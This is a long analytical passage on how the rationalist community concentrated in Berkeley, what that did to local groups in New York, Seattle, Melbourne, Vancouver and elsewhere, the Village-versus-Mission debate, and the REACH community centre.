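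Being near donors is partly a competitive advantage. Habryka has argued that when a community depends on a shared pool of money, people want to live where others decide how to spend it, because they fear losing out if they are absent. But if every applicant moves to Berkeley, none has an advantage over the others, and the donors have no more money to give than before. The community as a whole benefits only if donors choose better projects when they know the applicants personally.

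### Movements that gathered before they spread

Before any hub existed, Yudkowsky argued in an early essay that religions owe much of their energy to believers meeting others in person who share their cause. He guessed that if all his readers lived within five miles of one another, they would get much more done out of "sheer motivation". Mingyuan cited this idea as her first reason for wanting an in-person community. The idea supports gathering, but a churchgoer gets this motivation from a local congregation and doesn't need to live near every other believer.

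A commenter on *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* made a historical argument for gathering in one place. The commenter wrote that new religions without state backing typically begin small and in one place, then grow after their members have spent enough time together, while those that spread too early break apart. The examples were the Jews in the desert, the English Puritans who went to North America and the Mormons who settled in Utah. On this view, rationalists outside Berkeley were unhappy for the same reason a Mormon outside Utah might have been a century ago. Their movement was still consolidating elsewhere and would grow later.

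The commenter also gave counterexamples. Early Christians were scattered across the Roman Empire, and missionaries spread through the Americas. The commenter suggested that these cases might support the rule, because they produced different sorts of communities. That seems too generous to the theory, since Christianity became the largest religion in the world. The list of successes also includes only groups that survived. To test the theory, one would need to know how many sects gathered in one place and then died out.

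The commenter also noted that people who expect advanced AI soon may not be able to wait for a community to mature before it spreads. Someone replied in agreement and hoped that rationalists could find a way to do it faster than religions had.

Two years later, commenters on *The Rationalist Community’s Location Problem* argued both for and against gathering by comparing rationalists to religious groups. One wrote that if all the Catholics lived in Rome, most of the world would not care much about Catholicism. Another answered that the Amish and the Mormons, who concentrate in particular regions, were gaining believers more effectively than the Catholics. A third thought that Catholicism would disappear in a generation if every Catholic lived in a different town. The Amish are a poor model because they grow mostly by having large families, while rationalism has relied on adults who find it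 online.

According to the most useful reply in that exchange, rationalists should live in many places if they mainly want to spread what they already know, but should work together in person if they are still developing new techniques, so that they can do hard work and pass on what they learn from failed experiments. This distinction is sensible, but a team of ten can work together in person in any city.

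The Mormons may also be a better example of a compromise than of a single hub. Another commenter described Salt Lake City as their cultural capital, which supplies material to congregations elsewhere. Blogs and podcasts do something similar for rationalists, but they can't build friendships or set the customs of a local group.

### Were there enough people for two hubs?

The argument that most clearly supports a single hub is that the community was too small for more than one. When someone proposed building a second hub alongside Berkeley, a commenter replied that New York had long been one, but that the community had probably never had enough people or commitment to sustain several. If a hub needs, say, 300 people and only 400 are willing to move, a second hub would leave both too small.

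Nobody has shown how many people a community needs at minimum, and the number must depend on the purpose. A weekly meetup can survive with very few people, as New York's did. A job market in which someone can change employers several times needs far more. Another commenter objected that New York and Melbourne had seemed to have plenty of people until Berkeley repeatedly recruited their core members. If so, the gathering partly caused the shortage, so the shortage can't be the reason for it.

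Habryka suspected that the wider rationalist community "basically wouldn't exist" without its hub in Berkeley. Mingyuan based part of her case on this assumption but doubted it in a footnote. She could imagine that without one large hub, local groups would become more important, as they had been in New York's early days, and might grow stronger because they kept their members. Vaniver agreed with the footnote. He thought the Bay Area, New York, Boston and Seattle would all have had communities even if MIRI had been in Oxford, though people would have been less likely to see one of them as the centre.

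New York had a strong weekly group in 2010, before MIRI and CFAR had settled in Berkeley, which supports those who doubt the case for gathering in one place. But Berkeley may have made possible the later community of paid staff, shared offices and group houses.

Whether the community could survive losing its hub is a separate question. By 2020 MIRI and CFAR shared a senior member of staff, Anna Salamon, and LessWrong relied on CFAR for much of its administration, so one organisation could not easily leave without the others. Mingyuan also described several attempts, made for fun, to draw all the social and professional ties among Bay Area rationalists. Everyone always turned out to be connected, and she concluded that no group could leave without disrupting the rest. The drawings are weak evidence for that, because two close-knit halves joined by a single friendship would also count as connected.

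Vaniver was more optimistic. He thought the in-person community had mostly survived the quarantines and temporary departures of 2020, and would probably also survive MIRI moving to Boston if many of the other organisations stayed.

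## The case that Berkeley emptied groups in other cities

In a footnote to *Location Discussion Takeaways*, mingyuan called the loss of members from local groups the "Berkeley brain drain". Three years earlier, Zvi Mowshowitz had written in *What Is Rationalist Berkley’s Community Culture* that many of the community's best members were leaving for Berkeley, "hollowing out and devastating their local communities".

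*The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* is the fullest collection of evidence. In it, Evan Gaensbauer gathered stories from Melbourne, Seattle and Vancouver, quoted Mowshowitz on New York, and asked people from Melbourne and Seattle to add what they knew. Gaensbauer organised the Vancouver group and Mowshowitz belonged to the New York one, so each knew his own city firsthand and other places mostly from conversation. Neither gave attendance figures from before and after the departures.

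### New York

Mowshowitz told Gaensbauer that most of the "high-level" rationalists who had started in New York now lived in Berkeley. He said their departure had made the New York group collapse outright for years. It had recovered, but then two more vital members left for Berkeley and the group almost lost its only space. He added that leaders of groups in other cities often told him similar stories.

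Mowshowitz did not date the collapse. The New York group was thriving in late 2010 and drew 7 to 15 people a week in November 2017, so the bad years presumably came in between. Attendance in 2017 was no higher than at the founding meetup eight years earlier, even though New York is the largest city in the country, which fits his account. But LessWrong was in decline in 2015 and 2016, and that probably reduced the number of newcomers everywhere, including in cities that nobody left.

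Another New Yorker, who hosted the weekly meetup at home, supported part of the story. The host said it felt pointless to build a community anywhere else, since any committed rationalist would probably move to Berkeley before long, and that constantly losing friends was very hard. But the host was unsure whether the gathering was bad overall, and thought that most people who had put a lot into the community would be personally better off in Berkeley. If the host is right, these people have good reason to move, and their leaving gives those who remain more reason to follow.

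The host also quoted the disheartened member who expected capable newcomers to leave. This member's friends had moved away, and the member no longer wanted to look after the new members, who were about ten years younger. The member feared having wasted a decade on friendships that could not last.

Mowshowitz reacted in much the same way. He said he would put work into New York if he thought it would produce a community he could belong to long-term. But he did not know how to stop Berkeley from raiding whatever he built, so he did not do the work. New York lost some of his effort even though he never moved, and a count of departures would not include that loss.

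A commenter suggested that New York could offer something Berkeley didn't. Rationalist groups could specialise, much as universities are known for different departments, perhaps starting with a remedy for whatever people most disliked about the Bay Area. Mowshowitz was interested, but he wanted a speciality that would keep people in New York even when others tried to recruit them, and he warned that a failed attempt could be a disaster. His example was MetaMed, a medical research company that members of the community had started. When it failed, New York lost several key people, including Sarah Constantin, who was living in Berkeley by 2017. In her case a local employer collapsed first, so recruitment from Berkeley cannot explain all of New York's losses.

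### Seattle

According to Gaensbauer, Seattle's organisers had turned their rationalist group into an effective altruist one, as Vancouver's organisers began to do around 2013. Rationalist meetings revived in 2015 with a reading group for Yudkowsky's Sequences. Then money began to flow into AI safety organisations in Berkeley. In less than two years Seattle lost at least half a dozen members, some of them organisers, and the reading group stopped meeting regularly for over a year. The rationalists and effective altruists more or less merged to survive. By 2018 they were thriving again, though people were still leaving for Berkeley.

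The founder of the reading group disputed part of this in the comments. They had started it after attending a CFAR workshop in January 2015, and left it with capable people when they moved away in late 2016. As far as the founder knew, it had met weekly ever since without a significant break. Gaensbauer replied that he had edited the post, but it still contains the claim about a gap of more than a year.

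The founder's account suggests where the claim may have come from. Seattle once had a LessWrong meetup, but people dropped it in favour of an effective altruist one, and for a while the city had no rationalist meetings. Gaensbauer may have heard about that gap and dated it too late. If so, the organisers had switched to effective altruism because they preferred it, and they stayed in Seattle.

The founder agreed that people had left for Berkeley and thought that the membership was probably quite different by 2018. But Seattle also had several rationalist group houses by then. It had lost a lot of people and kept going, partly because it was large and partly because someone had handed over the reading group properly. CFAR's effect on the city was mixed, since one of its alumni started the reading group in the same year that another, Stephanie Zolayvar, left.

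### Melbourne

Melbourne may have had the most to lose. It had effective altruist charities, start-ups and shared houses, and Gaensbauer reported that it had become a hub second only to the Bay Area. Then a whole generation of the local community's leading members moved there at about the same time.

Gaensbauer learned this when he met several of the people who had left in Berkeley. They had mixed feelings. They believed the move was clearly worth it because they could do more about existential risk in California, but one of them, Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, was uneasy about so many people going at once. Gaensbauer thought their leaving might have wrecked a system that had been training capable rationalists for years.

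Losing six organisers in one year is worse for a group than losing one a year for six years. New organisers learn mainly by helping experienced ones, and if the experienced ones all leave at once, nobody is left to teach the work or to introduce newcomers to the older members.

Melbourne seems to have escaped the worst of this. Gaensbauer had the impression that separate effective altruist organising picked up at about that time and that, with the remaining rationalists, the community was doing well by 2018. He called it a lucky exception, because he had heard of groups elsewhere that collapsed and took years to recover, if they recovered at all. He had heard about the Melbourne departures from emigrants, who could explain why they left but were less well placed to describe the group afterwards. *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022) lists a Melbourne LessWrong group that met monthly.

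### Vancouver

Vancouver lost fewer people, but its group still stopped functioning for a time after members came home dejected from CFAR workshops. Many then drifted to the city's effective altruist organisations. Those uninterested in effective altruism were left with hardly any personal connection to other rationalists. Gaensbauer wrote that everyone was still in town, but that together they achieved less than he would have expected from them individually. He later mentioned that organising had lapsed for almost a year.

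He did not blame Berkeley. He thought the Bay Area had partly caused the trouble, but that people in Vancouver had "depressed ourselves" by dwelling on how inadequate they seemed in comparison. They cheered up after Mowshowitz and others began to criticise the Berkeley community publicly in 2017, because they stopped believing that it ran perfectly. By May 2018 he thought the Vancouver group was doing better than ever.

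This first-hand evidence complicates the claim that Berkeley weakened other groups simply by drawing away their members. If a group can fall apart while its members stay in the city, low morale may also have caused some of the trouble in cities that did lose people. But morale in Vancouver was low because members believed that everything important happened in Berkeley, and every well-known rationalist who moved there made that easier to believe.

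### London, Boston and other cities

The evidence from London is thin. One visitor in the 2020s was surprised to find so little of a rationalist community there, considering how many Londoners read LessWrong and how active the effective altruists were. The visitor suggested that Berkeley had a head start, that Britain had no organisation like Lightcone, and that British people might be less weird, but did not list organisers leaving for California among these reasons. Sam Hilton had started London's effective altruism group as a volunteer project in 2012, and in 2016 he took a year out to run it full time, with money from local members. Londoners who might have hosted rationalist meetups could instead have joined this better-supported group in their own city.

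Boston's rationalists had organised around a group house, and one overview of effective altruism in the city described the rationalist community as defunct since the house broke up. This is weak evidence about Berkeley, because houses break up for many reasons, but it resembles New York's scare over its only meeting space. A volunteer group often depends on one home, and it loses both its hosts and its venue when the residents move.

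Gaensbauer also heard good news. Organisers in the Czech Republic and the Netherlands reported a lot of success, and the number of rationalist houses in Montreal had doubled in a few months. A Berlin organiser had recently run a third open LessWrong meetup there and saw little of the status competition that people described in the Bay Area. All these places are outside the United States, and visas made it harder for people there to move to Berkeley.

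This is a poor sample that could overstate or understate Berkeley's effect. People with a grievance were more likely to answer a post about losing friends to Berkeley, while members of a group that had stopped meeting altogether might no longer have been reading LessWrong.

Surveys seem to offer a fairer test, but those cited in the comments on Gaensbauer's post counted everyone equally, from the person who ran three events a month to the person merely willing to fill in a form. One commenter worried that the movement had one or two huge hubs, almost nothing in the middle, and many groups about a hundredth the size that were struggling to exist. Another pointed to surveys of effective altruists and Slate Star Codex readers, which showed plenty of medium-sized communities, and the first plotted the data and agreed. Still, if Berkeley attracted the most active members, a city could keep nearly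 all its readers and lose most of the people who ran its events.

### Could groups replace the organisers they lost?

Gaensbauer's general argument was that groups were sending their most capable members to Berkeley much faster than they could prepare others to take over.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose a city has 10 organisers, each organiser keeps 8 regulars coming, and 5% of regulars become organisers each year. Suppose too that 20% of organisers stop each year for ordinary reasons, such as a new baby or a job in another city, and that a further 30% leave for Berkeley:

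- regulars: 10 × 8 = 80
- new organisers: 80 × 5% = 4, a gain of 40%
- ordinary losses: 10 × 20% = 2
- departures for Berkeley: 10 × 30% = 3
- organisers after one year: 10 + 4 − 2 − 3 = 9

The group would grow by 20% a year if nobody left for Berkeley, but the departures make it shrink by 10% a year, so it loses half its organisers in under seven years. The number of regulars falls at the same rate, because each organiser can keep only eight of them coming.

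The outcome depends heavily on the share of regulars who become organisers. If one regular in 16 became an organiser each year, instead of one in 20, the group could lose half its organisers every year without shrinking. Nobody has measured this share in any of the cities, so the example can show that Gaensbauer's argument is coherent, but not that it was true of Seattle or New York. The assumed loss of 30% a year to Berkeley may also be too high for a large group. Seattle lost at least six members in under two years, but only some of them were organisers.

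A small group can lose all its organisers in one year, a risk that an average rate doesn't show. Suppose a group has three organisers, each with a 50% chance of stopping in a given year, as in the example. If they decide independently, the chance that all three stop in the same year is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. With only the ordinary losses of 20%, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the pull of Berkeley makes a total loss about 16 times as likely. The real risk is higher because friends often move together, as they did from Melbourne.

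A group that loses all its organisers at once has trouble recovering. Regulars usually become organisers by coming to meetups, helping out and eventually hosting one, and they can't do that when there are no meetups. This could explain why New York went years without a healthy group despite having many potential members.

### Berkeley's own supply of recruits

Gaensbauer thought that even people in Berkeley who valued other cities only as sources of talent should worry about this. Berkeley's community lost members too, and it had historically depended on rationalists from elsewhere to replace them. If enough local groups collapsed at the same time, Berkeley would run short of recruits and begin to shrink.

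The table compares the effect on the invented city's group of losing 30% of its organisers to Berkeley each year with the effect of losing 20%, the most it can lose without shrinking.

| Share leaving for Berkeley each year | Organisers left after 5 years | Organisers left after 10 years | Total moved after 5 years | Total moved after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.9 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 19.5 |
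| 20% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Berkeley gains more people at the higher rate for the first nine years, but by the tenth it has gained more at the lower rate. At the lower rate, the other city also still has all 10 of its organisers, with two more ready to move the next year.

Whether the faster rate is a mistake therefore depends partly on how much time people think they have. One commenter made an exception to the case for healthy local groups for people who expected advanced AI very soon and thought it very dangerous, since they might want to use up whatever was available. Mowshowitz wanted far more resources to go into existential risk, but he doubted that the work required people to sacrifice everything else. He argued that nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive or what would help, and that the field was not really short of money. Another commenter wondered whether using volunteers up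 might be the way to get the most out of them. Gaensbauer thought this unlikely, because organisations that tried it had higher turnover and had not improved enough to make up for it.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that Berkeley got its recruits from local groups. Many people reached the community through blogs or CFAR workshops, and others were already coming to the Bay Area for technology jobs or university. So Berkeley could probably have survived losing quite a few meetups. Gaensbauer came close to accepting this in the comments on his own post. He thought a general collapse was quite unlikely for the foreseeable future because groups abroad were more stable.

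Gaensbauer returned to the subject in *Changes in Community Dynamics* (2022). He had changed his mind about much of the earlier post and no longer organised a group. He believed that effective altruism, which was larger and growing faster, now accounted for most of the migration to the Bay Area. But he still thought the whole supply of talent could fail if too many groups lost their organisers at once. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which funded local organisers, advertised the work as good preparation for other jobs and mentioned that many former organisers had gone on to work elsewhere in the movement, so it should have expected to lose good organisers. The Centre had also spent more than a year trying to keep important city and national groups going through changes of leadership, but Gaensbauer thought it was too early to tell how well this would work.

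### Local effort and new arrivals

Jacob Falkovich, who came home to New York from CFAR's mentor workshop in 2018 wanting to improve the Tuesday meetups, gave the most cheerful answer to Mowshowitz. He argued that over a few decades people would move in and out of New York and Berkeley several times as their jobs and their children's schools changed. Some of the people closest to him had moved from the Bay Area to New York, and he asked whether people in the Bay Area should complain that New York was draining their community.

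New arrivals can replace members who leave a New York group, since the city attracts people from everywhere. This is harder in a smaller city with fewer jobs. New arrivals also don't replace an organiser unless one of them is willing to organise.

Falkovich's other argument applies more widely. He thought that work on a local group brought quick rewards, such as a better meetup the next Tuesday, as well as friendships that might last for decades. Within about two months of his return, his own group had hosted a famous writer. On this view, an organiser whose co-host leaves next year has still had a good year. His argument is a better answer to Mowshowitz's fear of wasted work than to the member who had spent ten years on friendships and lost them.

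Gaensbauer said that of all the responses to his post, Falkovich's came closest to the attitude he wanted rationalists outside the Bay Area to adopt. He thought groups had to give members reasons to stay and outsiders reasons to come, and should take more responsibility for doing so. He was eager to help groups whose losses kept them from starting useful projects. He had much less sympathy for people who mainly wanted a fairer share of the affection and good company that Berkeley seemed to enjoy.

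He recommended the method he had used in Vancouver. On the group's Facebook page, he ran one poll on when members were free and another on what they wanted to do. He then invited people who wanted the same activity at the same time to small meetups, many of which other members hosted. Members also used the page to find housemates. The number of rationalist houses rose by two in six to eight months.

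Finding other hosts was probably the most important step. Someone who agrees to run one board game evening has started to become an organiser, so recruiting hosts raises the share of regulars who organise, a share that matters a lot in the invented example. It also means that if one organiser moves away, others still know how to run a meetup. But six good months is a short trial, and Vancouver had an advantage because most of its members couldn't easily leave.

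Student groups lose members to graduation every year. One rationalist who visited several at top American universities was optimistic about them because they have a natural supply of new members and expect people to leave. Some still fall apart when an especially good organiser leaves, though at least one had survived several changes of leadership. City groups have no yearly intake of students, so they have to seek out newcomers.

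### What movers owed the groups they left

Benquo, a Berkeley blogger, argued that people who recruit others into a community must help take care of them. Gaensbauer applied this argument to cities. A capital draws resources from the entire country, he wrote, and if it keeps recruiting citizens, it should support them. People elsewhere felt that Berkeley had used up whole groups and given little back. In the comments, though, Gaensbauer doubted that arguing about what Berkeley owed would solve anyone's problems.

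Some departures may have done more good overall than harm to the groups left behind. One commenter argued that a technical AI researcher in Japan would probably achieve more by joining an existing research group, most of which were in the Bay Area, than by trying to start one in Japan. But the commenter suspected that people in other kinds of work would benefit less from moving, and might do better to stay and build up another hub. Many organisers do other kinds of work, and losing them may hurt a local group most.

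A member in Philadelphia, replying to Gaensbauer's 2022 post, had once thought that people who could stay motivated without much company had a duty to stay where they were, because someone who had just failed a university entrance exam in Minneapolis, for example, deserved to find ambitious people nearby. The member had become less sure. The few people in Philadelphia with interesting projects did not seem to be helping the others much, and at meetups someone too often explained that free will was an illusion and so there was no point in trying to fix anything. This is a fair challenge to the idea that talented people benefit a group simply by staying. It applies less to organisers, since without them there may be no meetups.

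Raymond Arnold, who had himself left New York, advised people moving to Berkeley to try to find a replacement first. He thought that anyone whom others relied on should always be training a successor, he wrote in *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*.

In the invented city, the group would go back to growing by 20% a year if each of the three people who leave for Berkeley every year first found one extra organiser. It would still grow by 5% if only half of them did. The group would gain nothing from successors who would have taken on the work anyway.

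New York's early history is encouraging, since the group did better after Will Ryan took over from Jasen Murray. But Arnold also thought that extremely few people could see what needed doing and then do it. Organisers with that ability were the hardest to replace, and AI safety organisations had good reason to want them too.

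## The case that Berkeley drew people away from their aims

Organisers elsewhere complained that they were losing their most capable members to Berkeley. In August 2017 Sarah Constantin, one of the New Yorkers who had moved there, published *The Craft is Not The Community*, which started an argument about what those people did after they arrived. She was fond of Berkeley's rationalists and glad to live among them. She thought they were good at looking after one another but poor at projects meant to change anything outside their own circle.

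### A good home and a poor workplace

Constantin judged a culture by what it rewards and punishes in practice. By that test, she thought, Berkeley's core value was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". Members had set up shared houses and were planning a baugruppe, a block of homes that its future residents develop together. They also had early plans for a centre where children would direct their own education, and had begun to develop mutual aid groups and a way to settle disputes. She lived on a street with friends for neighbours, and thought hardly anyone else her age did.

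She argued that a project with an outside goal needs different rules from a home. The project has to turn away people who aren't good enough and expect results from the rest, while a home has to take people in. Residents can't replace their neighbours with better ones, and a community with several generations can't exclude a child who doesn't meet its standards.

Constantin wanted to separate this work from the social community. Rationalists who had done well in business mostly worked for ordinary companies, and she worked in drug development at a firm with no link to the community. She thought AI research, training in good judgement and even philosophical discussion should likewise recruit people with strong records, whoever their friends were. In her view, AI research gained nothing from hiring mainly within one social circle, and the community gained little from the research, which didn't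 teach its members practical skills such as babysitting or settling quarrels between housemates.

This is a sensible argument with little evidence behind it. Constantin named no project that failed because it was too close to the community. She also doubted that a close-knit Berkeley made anyone more rational. She first wrote that members did no better than other educated people on a standard test of cognitive bias, but corrected herself because members had done significantly better on such questions in LessWrong's 2012 survey than the participants in the original studies. Her rule is harder to follow in a field that few people take seriously. She wanted colleagues who were both competent and committed to the goal, and in the 2010s a good share of the people committed to reducing AI risk were rationalists.

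### Where Mowshowitz disagreed

Zvi Mowshowitz, replying from New York, accepted Constantin's description but thought she had treated its most alarming part as background. If she was right, many of the people most able to save the world had moved into a culture that encouraged them to live well instead. He cited a 2008 essay by the investor Paul Graham, who thought that people absorb a message from living in any great city. In New York the message was to get richer, and in Berkeley, where Graham had not found much ambition, it was to live better. Mowshowitz concluded that Berkeley's culture had prevailed over the rationalists' own.

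Both writers valued a supportive community. Mowshowitz wanted to keep welcoming outcasts and did not expect everyone to work on saving the world. But the two disagreed about whether the community needed a purpose beyond its members' welfare. Constantin thought people with outside goals could pursue them with other colleagues, but Mowshowitz thought a community had already failed if its members had to pursue their ambitions elsewhere.

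He therefore wanted to change the community. He thought members should have some basic sympathy with Yudkowsky's Sequences, or be working towards it, and that the community should give the most honour to work on its larger aims. He also hoped that new projects would take their working culture from the community, so that their staff could resist outsiders who told them they would achieve more by worrying less about accuracy.

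A comfortable local culture may slowly draw people away from their work if they need friends outside their team who think it is worth doing. The culture hardly matters if a good team can supply its own motivation. Raymond Arnold's experience supports Mowshowitz's view that the culture matters, because Arnold said the ambitious "buzz" he felt on visits to the Bay Area had changed his life. But he could still feel it in 2017, when Mowshowitz feared it was disappearing.

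Mowshowitz admitted that residents could judge Constantin's description better than he could, so his alarm rested largely on her word. He was especially struck by her reply in the comments to a reader who had argued that the community fell somewhere between a town, which has few standards for its residents, and a chess club that accepts only strong players. She wrote that this might have been true in about 2012 but no longer was, which is one person's impression of a change over five years.

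Ben Hoffman, who posts as Benquo, was more pessimistic. In a comment that Gaensbauer reproduced in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, Hoffman wrote that he felt he needed to leave Berkeley. He suspected that the rationalist project had been real only briefly, if ever, and now served largely to help people find partners. Gaensbauer thought this went too far, because members of the community had built CFAR several years after LessWrong began, so any decline had not been immediate.

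Gaensbauer also offered a more ordinary explanation, that many of the rationalists who most wanted to save the world might have begun to think of themselves as effective altruists. The rationalist community would then look less ambitious even if the same people were doing the same work, perhaps in the same city. Mowshowitz agreed that this was part of the reason. MIRI's finances are consistent with it, since its largest backer was close to effective altruism. Rationalists in Berkeley had not given up on AI risk, though they may have lost interest in some of the community's other aims.

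*The Craft & The Community*, a long critique by a writer outside Berkeley, offers an explanation that depends less on the city and starts with the kind of reader the Sequences attracted. These people liked to read, speculate and debate, and when enough of them gathered in one place, they encouraged these habits in one another until they rarely acted. Volunteer projects also failed because the leader got nearly all the credit, so few people wanted to do the tedious jobs, and because volunteers left when something newer came along.

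The writer called all this speculation. The central claim was that the typical member had done about as well in life as they would have without the community, but nobody had a comparison group to test this. If the explanation is right, gathering in Berkeley may have made the problem worse, but the same people would probably have had the same trouble in Boston.

### Arnold's Village and Mission

In 2019, after moving to Berkeley, Arnold proposed a way to keep both the Village and the Mission. He wrote in *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* that people came for two main reasons. Some wanted a Village, a home among like-minded people, and others wanted to contribute to the Mission, which he defined broadly as making sure that everyone can flourish. In Berkeley, the Mission had come to focus on existential risk, especially from AI.

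Arnold's description of the city was nearly the opposite of Constantin's. He said the Mission had gained serious organisations over the previous ten years, while the Village had been neglected and still struggled to look after its own people. Money for AI safety had grown in the two years between the essays, which may explain part of the difference. The two writers may also have had different people in mind, since Constantin's street was already a village for its residents but not for a newcomer who knew nobody.

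Arnold thought the Village kept losing its best organisers because anyone capable of building it could probably also work on the Mission. Such people are rare, and he considered the Mission more important, so he did not want to hold them back. The Mission also gave its workers just enough company that finding a better home never became urgent. Mowshowitz had earlier asked whether Berkeley's leading members were depleting Berkeley as Berkeley had depleted other cities. A commenter on Gaensbauer's post replied that people working on existential risk did recruit from the local community, with "some debilitating effects", but the work badly needed those recruits.

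In Arnold's view, a single status ladder made matters worse. A newcomer with no friends or skills was at the bottom, and people who regularly dealt with billionaires were at the top. Someone who would have felt secure in an ordinary town compared themselves with people who knew Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds much of effective altruism. Even people with no wish to climb suffered, because friendship needs unhurried time and their friends were always busy.

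Arnold's essay therefore called for at least two ladders, so that a person could earn high standing in the Village by serving it well. He also thought most people in the Mission should contribute to the Village as a kind of tax, whether by giving money, throwing a party, welcoming strangers at events or keeping a spare bed for someone in trouble. For larger projects, he wanted organisers who would commit for at least two years and donors who would support them properly.

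The Mission and the Village would also have different standards. The Mission has to be able to tell people they aren't yet good enough for a job, or that their project is doing harm, so it can't promise they will feel safe. The Village should ask little enough of its members that someone who is ill or depressed for months can still belong. But Arnold did not think the Village could welcome everyone, because it would run out of time and money. He agreed with Constantin that a home and a workplace need different rules, and with Mowshowitz that even the home needs standards.

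He also agreed with Mowshowitz that this particular Village could not survive without the Mission. He had watched groups of atheists try to build something like a church and fail, because they had too little in common and no shared story to inspire them. The Mission benefited in return from a nearby Village, where people could explore the work for several years and decide it wasn't for them without feeling they had wasted their time. This is a good reply to Constantin, since an employer that demands results can hardly give people that chance.

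One reader objected that Arnold idealized traditional villages. Most settlements in history, such as mining towns and garrisons, existed for one purpose and then disappeared. The ones that lasted had several industries and a lot of intermarriage, while the rationalists depended mostly on technology jobs and the Mission. Arnold answered by citing a friend who had served on a military submarine and had never known closer bonds. The example shows that a single purpose can bring people together, but a submarine crew doesn't need to last for generations.

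The second ladder may be hard to build. According to *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, most of the senior or highly engaged effective altruists in Berkeley care mainly about the long-term future and work on AI safety. These are the people newcomers most want to meet, so running a good weekly dinner is unlikely to earn as much respect as working on AI safety.

### The REACH community centre

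The best-documented attempt to build something for the Village began in March 2018. Sarah Spikes, who comments on LessWrong as stardust, rented the ground floor of a Berkeley group house and opened the Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH. People could work there during the day, hold events in the evening and stay in one of two guest rooms.

Spikes had served on a committee that tried to make the community more welcoming. Before it started work, the Bay Area had only one open, community-wide event a year. She also answered messages from newcomers who wanted to get involved, but she wrote in *Reflections on Berkeley REACH* (2018) that she had little to offer them, because the most interesting conversations took place at other people's private events and she couldn't invite them. She would suggest meeting in person so that she could vouch for them later, but they rarely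 accepted, and she usually didn't hear from them again. She wrote that many established members, herself included, were lonely too.

CFAR's office had once been an informal meeting place, but it now required badges. When Spikes held effective altruism meetups there in February, her guests had to get past a locked door, a locked lift and a gate that was sometimes locked.

She paid the first month's rent of $4,500 herself and spent about $1,000 on supplies. The Centre for Effective Altruism then refused her a grant, partly because she had not defined success clearly enough. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also turned her down, partly because REACH was not yet a registered charity. Small donors were more willing, and within little more than two weeks they had pledged $2,500 a month. In June the landlord raised the rent to $6,000. If the pledges had stayed the same, the amount that Spikes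 had to find each month from guest rooms and one-off gifts would have risen by three quarters:

- before: $4,500 − $2,500 = $2,000
- after: $6,000 − $2,500 = $3,500

Neither figure includes pay for Spikes, although managing the centre took 10 to 30 hours a week. She took a part-time job to cover her bills.

In *Humans need places*, Hoffman used the fundraiser to argue that those who recruit people owe them care. He thought that unless the support matched the recruiting, Berkeley would draw people in and burn them out. He also criticised funders for asking applicants to predict their impact, because someone with an experimental project had to either promise a plan they did not expect to follow or stick to it after it had turned out to be bad. Useful work that was hard to measure would get no money.

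A critic replied that funders did support uncertain projects, including the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative itself. The critic also thought it absurd to build more meeting spaces in the Bay Area, which already had many group houses and parties, when other places needed them more. But many of those houses and parties were private, and Spikes had opened REACH for people who couldn't get into them.

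Spikes criticised the Centre for Effective Altruism less than her supporters did. She wrote that funding REACH at the start would have been risky, and that the Centre was not wrong to prefer organisers with more experience and probably less money of their own. Mowshowitz compared the Centre to a bank that lends only to people who don't need the loan, and pointed out that REACH would have cost it a very small part of its budget.

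Hoffman's principle is attractive, but it is hard to say who it applies to, because nobody coordinated the moves to Berkeley. MIRI may owe something to a researcher it persuaded to move, but it is less clear who owes anything to a reader who found the community online and came uninvited. The principle works better for individuals, since a person who urges a friend to move can at least help them find a room and introduce them to others.

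REACH did attract people. In its first three months, between 3 and 10 people usually worked there during the day, and regular events drew 10 to 40. Spikes counted 50 visits in one week in late April. The guest rooms were about a quarter full in March and at least three quarters full in May. Her counts were rough because people often overlooked the sign-in sheet, and they don't show how many visitors would have met somewhere else. Arnold's case is more telling, because he already had several friends in the Bay Area when he moved there from New York. He wrote in *Thoughts on the REACH Patreon* that the area had not felt like home until he went to one of the centre's weekly meetups several months later.

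Social space may also have helped outside projects. In the comments on *Humans need places*, a member of the LessWrong team recalled working on the site and holding events in an earlier space, which Spikes was now making more public. The commenter said the three residents who had kept that space going had been a big help in relaunching LessWrong. This is slight evidence against separating community from work as fully as Constantin wanted.

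Hoffman withdrew his own contribution in November 2018 and gave his reasons in *Why I am no longer supporting REACH*. In June, Spikes had asked a close friend of Hoffman's to stay away until someone could investigate complaints. Hoffman did not know what the complaints were, and he got no answer when he asked about progress in September. He thought the owner of a private home could exclude a guest without explanation, but a community centre had to tell its members the reasons.

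Spikes replied that the main accusation was already public and that she had received other reports in confidence. She had no experience with investigations, so she had arranged for a panel, which then had to handle a more urgent case. She regretted the delay. Hoffman still believed that the community should fund such institutions and thought REACH might have done better with more money.

The host of a private party can keep someone out by not inviting them, but a place that is open to everyone needs somebody to decide fairly who may not come. Arnold was probably right that a village needs some limits on who can join, but enforcing them takes skill and time, and REACH depended on one unpaid organiser.

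### What newcomers found

*Something about Status Ladders in Berkeley* describes two months there as largely positive but also scary. The author saw what seemed to be a clear pecking order, and some of the people who claimed to be above it took part in it. Several times, when the author expressed unease about someone, the listener asked "Why do you think that?" in a way that assumed the author was wrong.

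Another reader hadn't felt welcome in Berkeley either, but wondered whether a lack of confidence was to blame. A Berkeley resident suggested that hosts could leave people out without any ill will, because they had more friends than they could invite and easily forgot the hundredth person on their mental list. The resident thought a newcomer could often get in only when somebody else moved away or lost interest, but expected the community to split into two or three groups as it grew, which would make more room.

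It is hard to know how much weight to give the original account. The author falsified a quarter of the personal details to avoid being recognized, and several readers complained that they couldn't tell what had happened. People who settled in easily also had less reason to write about their experience.

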